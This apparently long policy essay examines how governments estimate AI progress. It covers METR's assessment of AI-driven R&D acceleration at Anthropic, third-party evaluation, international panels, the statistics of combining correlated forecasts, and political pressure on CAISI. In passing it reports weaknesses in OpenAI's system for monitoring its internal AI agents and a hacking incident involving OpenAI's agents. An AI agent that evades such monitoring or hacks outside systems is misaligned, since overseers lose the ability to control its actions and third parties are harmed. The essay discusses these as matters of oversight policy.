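Secret evidence may be the hardest difference to overcome. If Body A's short estimate depends on intercepted messages, its staff can't explain to colleagues who lack clearance why their estimate differs. Giving everyone in the room clearance would fix that, but the public would get a number without the reasons for it. The Kansas group also meets in private, but anyone can later compare its estimate with the taxes the state collected. If the AI estimate and the test results are both classified, outsiders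 can't check the estimate even afterwards.

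## The case for leaving rival estimates to outside bodies

Separate official forecasts cost money, and some people doubt that a government should pay for more than one. Non-profit evaluators, universities and international panels already publish their own judgements of AI, and licensed private assessors may join them. On this view, a government needs one good testing centre of its own, and outsiders will tell it when it is wrong.

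OpenAI proposed a version of this in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal law on advanced AI. It wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI (now CAISSI), the civilian testing centre, while leaving developers free to share their models with outside testers. The blueprint called for "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan (2026) reviewed each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and found that much of the outside expertise the blueprint relied on did not exist yet.

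Outside bodies have freedoms that an official estimator lacks. They choose their own questions, ministers cannot dismiss their staff, and they can publish without a government's permission. The research group Epoch AI, for example, publishes its own figures on how far Chinese models trail American ones. But outside bodies usually have no right to see what a developer wants to keep private.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

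The non-profit evaluator METR had unusually extensive access to Anthropic when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI development at the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. If models help to build their successors, capabilities could grow faster than governments can test them. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited the researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

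METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. Anthropic also showed it scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) noted that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it was mostly checking the company's measurements rather than making its own. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public.

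On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence for the judgement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

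| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well, and the lowest estimates from those methods show hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Someone with only the index could reasonably doubt that progress had doubled.

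METR also based its judgement on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, found many of METR's conclusions close to his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

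The redactions matter most for the question of what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. By that guess, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

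In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A rough calculation in Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) suggests that this is not far from what a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would require. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions.

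### What the August report left out

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

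According to Brinsa, METR thought that "about double" would have been a more informative description of the speed-up than Anthropic's "less than double". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The wording still mattered because it publicly placed the speed-up below double when the company's private analysis was inconclusive.

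Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing is consistent with outside scrutiny having hastened the admission, although Anthropic didn't give that as its reason.

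This is the best recent evidence for relying on outsiders. An official estimator that read only the August report would not have learned how close the private estimate was to the threshold. METR (2026) had also found in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

Still, a rival estimate is less useful when nobody else can check it. Cotra had argued this in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other people can tell the competent ones from the overly friendly ones. She thought METR had come fairly close to this standard in its August investigation of a hacking incident involving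 OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of it. Redaction on that scale isn't inevitable, though. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

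A correct outside estimate does little good if nobody responds to it. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses, and the Belfer Center published their work as *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They kept the 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

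Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

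The study measures what companies have disclosed, which may be much less than what they have done. A developer that quietly repairs a flaw counts as not responding, and so does one that announces a repair without crediting whoever found the flaw. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without a response would fall from 86% to 43%. Outsiders who test a model before release may also report problems privately, and the study would miss any problems that never appeared in a published report.

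One later case shows how hard it is to classify a response. In October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit group, reported weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this, so outsiders may not know whether the problem is gone.

The sample also includes government institutes, so the result isn't a reason to prefer official testers to outside ones. Both mostly lack the power to make anyone respond. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up.

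### Private assessors or a government one

OpenAI's blueprint would legally require some outside evaluation. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow safety requirements. Those above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations.

Khan doubted that this was the quickest route. The developer would pay the auditor, and few organizations are qualified. Private assessors make most sense when there is too much work for the government, which is why the federal programme that approves cloud computing services uses them, but there are only about five leading AI developers. A government team could start sooner, would not depend on the developers' fees, and could work more easily with classified evidence. Khan accepted that the workload might grow as companies release more versions and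 use more models internally, so a mix of government and private assessors could be reasonable.

METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a working year for one person. Repeating it twice a year at five developers would take roughly five full-time people, or about $2 million at $400,000 each. That excludes computing, which Anthropic supplied to METR for free, and hands-on testing would cost more. A government could afford that, and so could a few foundations. Finding the people would be harder than finding the money, as it would be for a second official estimator.

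Someone has to decide what the assessors measure, whoever employs them. Under the blueprint, CAISI would write the methods with developers and rely partly on measurements that the developers supply. Khan warned that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". A licence would also need to let assessors add their own tests, or they would all share the same blind spots.

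A government assessor also would not necessarily have more power over a release than an outside body. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system in June, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan suggested a smaller change to OpenAI's plan, which would give CAISI a limited extension if it missed its deadline.

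In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. They released it for comment, and it has no legal force. The draft includes a duty to report AI incidents, and Khan calculated that it implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, which is ten times the centre's current budget and more than UK AISI receives.

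If the government shared incident reports, every estimator, official or not, would have some of the same data. But a duty to report depends on a clear definition of an incident. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and Khan noted that four years later there was still no settled definition of the attacks it covers. Reporting also works poorly for open models, because developers can't see what people do with the models they download.

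### Two international panels

International panels offer a judgement that no single government controls. The older of the two main panels produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Around 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text.

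The International AI Safety Report came out in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. When experts disagree, it describes their views without voting or averaging. On loss of control, for instance, the 2025 report said that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. That is more candid than a single agreed number, but an official choosing a policy can find support in it for almost any view.

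The UN General Assembly set up the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must give the UN one summary report a year, with the first due for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. A member who disagrees with the report can try to have the objection included in it or publish the objection separately.

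Both panels can notice when a government's estimate is far from what most researchers believe. But they review existing research and don't test models themselves, so they have the same limitation as a congressional office without a laboratory. Their yearly reports are also too slow to settle a dispute about a model released last week. And the United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the UN panel and did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

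### Access by consent

The main objection to relying on outsiders is that the company they examine can dismiss them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR had that level of access by mid-October.

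Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor because a supervisor has the state's authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the companies it assesses.

METR's own account gives the objection some support. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

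However, a law could make consent unnecessary. The EU's AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would let legislators see the evidence without handing it to competitors. For routine cases, Khan proposed that developers file unredacted copies of their safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer rule on disputed redactions.

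Voluntary access also has advantages over a subpoena. Anthropic's researchers explained to METR what the numbers meant, and a company's lawyers might allow much less explanation in a compulsory inspection. A government could keep voluntary access for exploratory work and use its legal powers when a company refuses an important request.

Outside bodies cannot force anyone to act on their findings, but they may not need to. Congress could require the official estimator to publish a reply to any serious outside finding within, say, 60 days, and require the developer to state what it had changed. The government would still make the decision, but it could no longer silently ignore the finding. A weak estimator might answer every finding with a few empty paragraphs, so someone would also have to check the replies.

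These remedies all work only if the government wants to be contradicted. If it doesn't, outsiders can still embarrass it by showing that its capability estimates are wrong, since they can test any model on public sale. They are much less able to challenge risk estimates that depend on secret intelligence about attackers.

There are also fewer independent outside bodies than a list of organizations suggests. METR says on its website that it is a partner of UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. UK AISI also provides staff support for the International AI Safety Report, and it planned to have METR review an incident in UK AISI's own testing. A government that counted all of these as separate checks on its estimate would count some of the same people more than once.

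## Whether more estimators make estimates more accurate

Such double counting matters because a second estimator improves accuracy only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. A short formula gives the size of the gain.

### What averaging does to an error

Suppose n estimators each forecast how many months remain until AI can do a certain task. Each is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over many forecasts. Each has a typical error of s months, where s is the standard deviation of the error and s² is its variance. The correlation between any two estimators' errors is r. If r is 0, one estimator's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, they all make the same error every time.

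The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n products of an error with itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different estimators' errors, each worth rs² on average. Dividing the total by n² gives:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change, so adding estimators averages out the errors specific to each one and leaves the errors they share. The table gives the typical error of the average, in months, when each estimator's typical error is 6 months.

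| Number of estimators | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Averaging the estimates of two equally accurate, independent estimators cuts the typical error by 29%. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the cut is only 5%, and even five such estimators would reduce a typical error of 6 months only to 5.5 months. A government with two estimators that correlate at 0.8 would gain more accuracy by making them less alike, so that the correlation fell to 0.5, than by founding three more of the same kind.

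The formula also assumes that the estimators are equally accurate. Suppose a good estimator has a typical error of 6 months and a weaker, independent one has a typical error of 12 months. Their plain average has a typical error of 6.7 months, which is worse than the good estimator alone. A plain average helps only if the weaker estimator's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the good one's. Giving the good estimator 80% of the weight would reduce the error to 5.4 months, but choosing those weights requires a record of how accurate each estimator has been.

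A recent contest between people and AI forecasting programs, or bots, shows how much weak members can reduce a team's accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. The other 264 bots were probably weaker on average, and many bots may also run on the same few underlying models. Bots can produce extra forecasts very cheaply, and the best are now about level with top human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But a government that used bots to multiply its estimates might gain very little independent information.

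### When everyone leans the same way

Correlated errors may still cancel out over time, since estimators who are all too early on one question may all be too late on the next. A shared bias doesn't cancel out. If every estimator is off by b months in the same direction on average, then:

mean squared error of the average = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose all the estimators share a bias that puts the arrival of AI capabilities 8 months too late, and each also makes an independent error of typically 6 months. One estimator then has a typical error of 10 months. Averaging two estimates reduces it to 9.1 months, and averaging five reduces it to 8.4. The average of a hundred would still be about 8 months out, but it would look very precise because asking a different hundred estimators would barely change it.

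Averaging improves accuracy most when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. If one forecast is 10 months too late and another is 4 months too late, their average is 7 months too late, which is no better on average than picking one at random. If the second is instead 4 months too early, the average is only 3 months too late. In August 1960, the American forecasts of Soviet missiles were all too high, and their average of about 133 was much further from the true figure of four than the Army and Navy's forecast of 50.

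### Fifty years of economic forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has published economic forecasts each winter since 1976, a long enough record to show how this works between official estimators. CBO (2023) compared the accuracy of those forecasts with that of the administration's and of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. For each two-year or five-year period, it subtracted the actual average from the forecast average. It then calculated the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The table shows that error, in percentage points, for four of the two-year forecasts. The comparisons begin in 1980 or 1981 and end with forecasts made in early 2021.

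| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real output | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Interest rate on 3-month Treasury bills | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

CBO compared its forecasts with the administration's across 20 combinations of variable and time span. CBO was statistically significantly more accurate in four, and the administration in none. In 16 comparisons between CBO and the private consensus, each was significantly more accurate in one. So Congress has received forecasts at least as good as the president's, but not dramatically better.

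If the private forecasters' errors had been independent, their consensus should have been much more accurate than CBO's forecast, because the average of 50 independent forecasts has about a seventh of the typical forecaster's error. CBO may be better than the typical private forecaster, and it can read private forecasts before it publishes its own, but it is very unlikely to be seven times better. The private forecasters' errors must therefore have been highly correlated.

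CBO's account of the errors supports this. Its large overestimates typically came in the same periods as other forecasters' because they all missed the same recessions, swings in oil prices and shifts in productivity. They were also slow to recognize the long fall in interest rates. Over five-year periods, forecasts of the 3-month Treasury rate were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points at CBO, 0.8 at the administration and 1.3 in the private consensus. Based on these rounded figures, this bias accounts for more than half of the mean squared error for both CBO and the consensus.

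The comparison isn't quite fair to any of them because they make different assumptions about policy. CBO generally has to assume that current law will continue, the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget, and private forecasters make their own guesses. In early 2009, private forecasters expected Congress to pass more stimulus, but CBO couldn't include it in its forecast. CBO partly corrects for this when it checks its budget projections. For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) removed the estimated effects of laws passed after it made the projections. An AI estimator would need a similar rule for new export controls or a pause in releases, or its record would mix forecasting errors with the effects of policy changes.

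### Does making forecasters agree help?

American states provide a larger sample, and only some of them require forecasters to agree on a revenue figure. In *State Tax Revenue Forecasting Accuracy*, Boyd and Dadayan (2014), of the State University of New York's Rockefeller Institute of Government, collected forecasts and results for income, sales and corporate taxes in all 50 states from 1987 to 2013. After removing likely reporting mistakes and the largest 1% of errors, they had 3,347 forecast errors for individual taxes.

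Some states' revenue is much harder to predict than others'. Alaska depends on oil and Nevada on gambling, so a large error there may not be a sign of poor forecasting. Boyd and Dadayan therefore applied one simple forecasting model to every state and used its error as a measure of difficulty. They compared forecasting arrangements with and without adjusting for difficulty. The table shows the median unadjusted error for the three taxes combined from 1987 to 2007.

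| Arrangement | States that use it | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus forecast | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Executive forecast | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Expert forecast | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Separate legislative forecast | 3.7% | 3.4% |

After the adjustment, none of the arrangements had a statistically significant association with accuracy. Boyd and Dadayan repeated the analysis with their own survey of state officials and got the same result. Consensus forecasting may have other advantages, but this study found no clear gain in accuracy from it.

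An earlier study was more favourable. Voorhees (2004) surveyed forecasters in 44 states about the procedures they used between 1990 and 1997 and compared the answers with each state's errors. He ranked six types of procedure by degree of consensus, from a single executive agency to an independent conference that has to agree. Boyd and Dadayan report that each step up this scale was associated with a fall in error of about 0.11 "standard errors". That effect is small, and consensus may not be the cause, since states whose politicians cooperate may also pay for better data and staff. Boyd and Dadayan judged the evidence for consensus to be slim but said the conclusion might still be right.

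They had no such doubts about combining forecasts. They read the research on business and economic forecasting as showing that even simple ways of combining forecasts reduce the average error and make extreme errors rarer. Consensus groups seem to do the same thing, yet they show no clear gain. One possible reason is that their members often start from the same tax records and economic outlook, so r is already high before they meet. Another is that states without a formal consensus may combine forecasts anyway. North Carolina's two branches, for example, reach an informal agreement that binds neither.

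Reaching agreement also takes time, and forecasts made further ahead are less accurate. Boyd and Dadayan found that the error grew by about half a percentage point for every ten weeks between preparing a forecast and the start of the fiscal year. If negotiating a consensus took three weeks, the delay would add about 0.15 points to the error, slightly more than consensus states' 0.1-point advantage in the table.

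The political scientists George Krause and James Douglas studied forecasts from 1987 to 2008 by state consensus groups of three to nine members. In their 2013 article, which they summarized for the *American Journal of Political Science*, they measured a group's diversity by how its members got their seats, which institutions they came from and which parties they belonged to. More diversity went with slightly better forecasts in groups of three or four, but with worse ones in larger groups, and increasingly so. They concluded that a large and varied group loses more from poor coordination than it gains from its members' extra information.

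Averaging can't explain that result, because an average needs no coordination. A committee does, since its members have to understand one another's models and bargain over a figure. By Krause and Douglas's estimates, Indiana has one of the best-designed groups. Michigan's and Florida's are too small and alike, and Kansas's is too large and varied. (These rankings describe how each group's make-up compares with the best combination of size and diversity, and a state with a poorly designed group may still forecast well.)

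One remedy they suggested was that panels rely solely on common information from their own independent staff. That should make agreement easier, but it would also make members' errors more correlated. Although shared evidence may help a group reach a decision, accurate estimates require at least some members to work from different evidence.

### A tournament for forecasters

The best evidence for pooling independent judgements comes from a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Five university-led teams recruited forecasters to give probabilities for about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a leader would lose office or a country would leave the euro. IARPA scored the forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and compared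 each team with the simple average of a separate control group's forecasts.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. It beat the control group's average by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project started with thousands of volunteers, but their number alone doesn't explain its success, because the control group's forecast was also an average of many people. The project trained its forecasters, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and put its best performers together. It called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". Research by Mellers and colleagues, cited in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that their advantage lasted over several years, so it was not mainly luck.

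The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams. They were more accurate than those who worked alone, which suggests that discussion doesn't have to make forecasts less accurate. Team members shared evidence and arguments but didn't have to agree on a number. Each gave a separate forecast, and the project's statisticians combined the results. This avoids most of the bargaining that Krause and Douglas thought made large panels worse.

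Its statisticians found that the average of many probabilities was often too cautious, and they improved it by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. An average can be too cautious because it doesn't account for estimators having different evidence. Suppose an event looks 50% likely at first, and two estimators each find evidence that raises the figure to 70%. The combined answer should be 70% if they found the same evidence, but about 84% if their evidence was independent, because the odds multiply. An official who receives two reports of a 70% risk can't tell which figure to use without knowing where each estimator got its evidence.

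A tournament with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions, most of which had a clear answer within a year, is very different from two government offices judging one AI model. The case for keeping scores and combining forecasts mechanically still applies fairly well to short-term capability estimates, but the improvement probably won't be the same size.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

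In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what AI had done (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
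|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
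| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Although these forecasters had different jobs, training and opinions about AI, they mostly missed in the same direction. Todd thinks this happened because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a recent burst of progress would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, which continued. Other forecasters had much the same public data, so many of them probably made a similar compromise.

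Todd's article is strong evidence of correlated error but weaker evidence of a lasting bias. One faster trend drove most of the misses, so the five rows of the table are closer to one observation than to five. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and scored some informal ones. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. If estimators all raise their forecasts in response, they could overshoot together when progress slows.

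An earlier exercise separates the effects of noise and shared error more clearly. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But on four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Pooling the forecasts removed much of the individual error, but it couldn't produce a view that few participants held.

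Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on some of the same subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior. Half of them thought AI would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research and somewhat too high on a software test. But their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion).

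AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, mostly erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. If a panel had included both them and the superforecasters, its members' estimates would have fallen on both sides of the truth for many questions, which is when averaging helps most. The panel would still have underestimated revenue. According to Todd, AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

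A government that wants more estimates can look for people who use different evidence or methods. It shouldn't choose a second team for the conclusions its members already hold, as the organizers of Team B did, and it can't simply add whichever group was right last time. It can then publish the spread of the estimates as well as the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts were low, but the most bullish quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. An official who saw only the median would not have known that a substantial minority expected much faster progress.

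### What would make a second AI estimator add information

Official estimators of AI have more in common than these forecasters did. They use some of the same public benchmarks, often run tests with the same software, and depend on the same few developers for access to models. UK AISI, for example, gives away a testing toolkit called Inspect, which METR and other evaluators have adopted. Sharing a toolkit saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it can affect the results of everyone who uses it.

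Nobody has published a measured correlation between the errors of official AI estimators, so the figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. It corresponds to a typical error of 6 months for each estimator, made up of a shared error of about 5.4 months from common tests and data and a separate error of about 2.7 months from the estimator's own choices and mistakes. A second estimator that ran the same tests more carefully could reduce only its separate error, and would have to use different tests or data to reduce the shared one.

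| What estimators share | How it could mislead all of them | What a second estimator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Faulty questions, or questions the model saw in training | Write new tests and keep them private |
| Testing software and settings | Too few attempts or poor tools hide what a model can do | Build its own tools and spend more on each task |
| Access before release | Everyone tests the same early version in a short time | Retest the released model for months |
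| Developers' own data | A company shows every estimator the same selection | Collect evidence from customers and victims of attacks |

Epoch AI cited analyses suggesting that between 5% and 10% of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified may be flawed. Those 25 to 50 tasks could distort every estimator's results in the same way. Different benchmarks don't necessarily provide independent evidence, either. Epoch AI noted that scores on its five benchmarks were quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect a model's general ability. A second estimator might therefore learn less by switching from one coding test to another than by watching people try to use the model in a real attack or defence exercise.

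Complete separation would also have a drawback, because when two estimators use different tests and get different answers, it is hard to tell whether one of them made a mistake. A sensible compromise is for both to run a few of the same tests, which would expose errors in execution, and spend most of their effort on separate ones. It would also help keep the correlation between their estimates low if neither saw the other's until both were finished.

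A central agency could do much of this by itself. Research on combining forecasts shows a gain from using several methods, and one agency can run several and average the results. That may reduce ordinary measurement error nearly as well as adding a second agency, and be considerably cheaper. Averaging does less to correct an assumption that the whole agency shares, such as UK AISI's about open internet access, but a second agency that recruited from the same small field might share that assumption too.

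A government could find out how much its second estimator adds by having both forecast the same capability questions and calculating the correlation between their errors. Twenty questions would give a rough answer. A measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, assuming the questions were reasonably independent and the errors roughly followed a bell curve. If the correlation stayed high, the government could change the second estimator's methods or spend the money on something else.

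Such scores would be little help in choosing between estimates of catastrophic risk. Among participants in the 2022 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about the risks of catastrophe by 2100.

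## Whether several estimators withstand political pressure better

The arithmetic of averaging assumes that estimators report what they believe. Officials who dislike an estimate may be able to stop that, and pressure on several estimators at once can bias them all in the same direction, as a shared benchmark can. Politicization is the bending, suppression or selection of an estimate to suit those in power. Officials can do it in at least four ways:

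- Suppress the estimate by classifying it or forbidding its publication.
- Dismiss its authors, which also warns their successors.
- Move the estimator's reporting line, so that it answers to someone with a stake in the result.
- Commission a friendlier rival and cite its estimate instead.

Two estimating offices should be harder to silence than one, but officials can also apply political pressure by commissioning a second estimator that is friendly to them.

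### CAISI from April to November 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had only then realized that Burns used to work there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. A political motive is plausible because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, but officials might also have worried about a former employee judging the company's models. On any of these accounts, the objection was to Burns rather than to CAISI's findings.

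The pressure extended to CAISI's published work. On 9 June, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those who gave the instruction. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between offices may have contributed to the pause.

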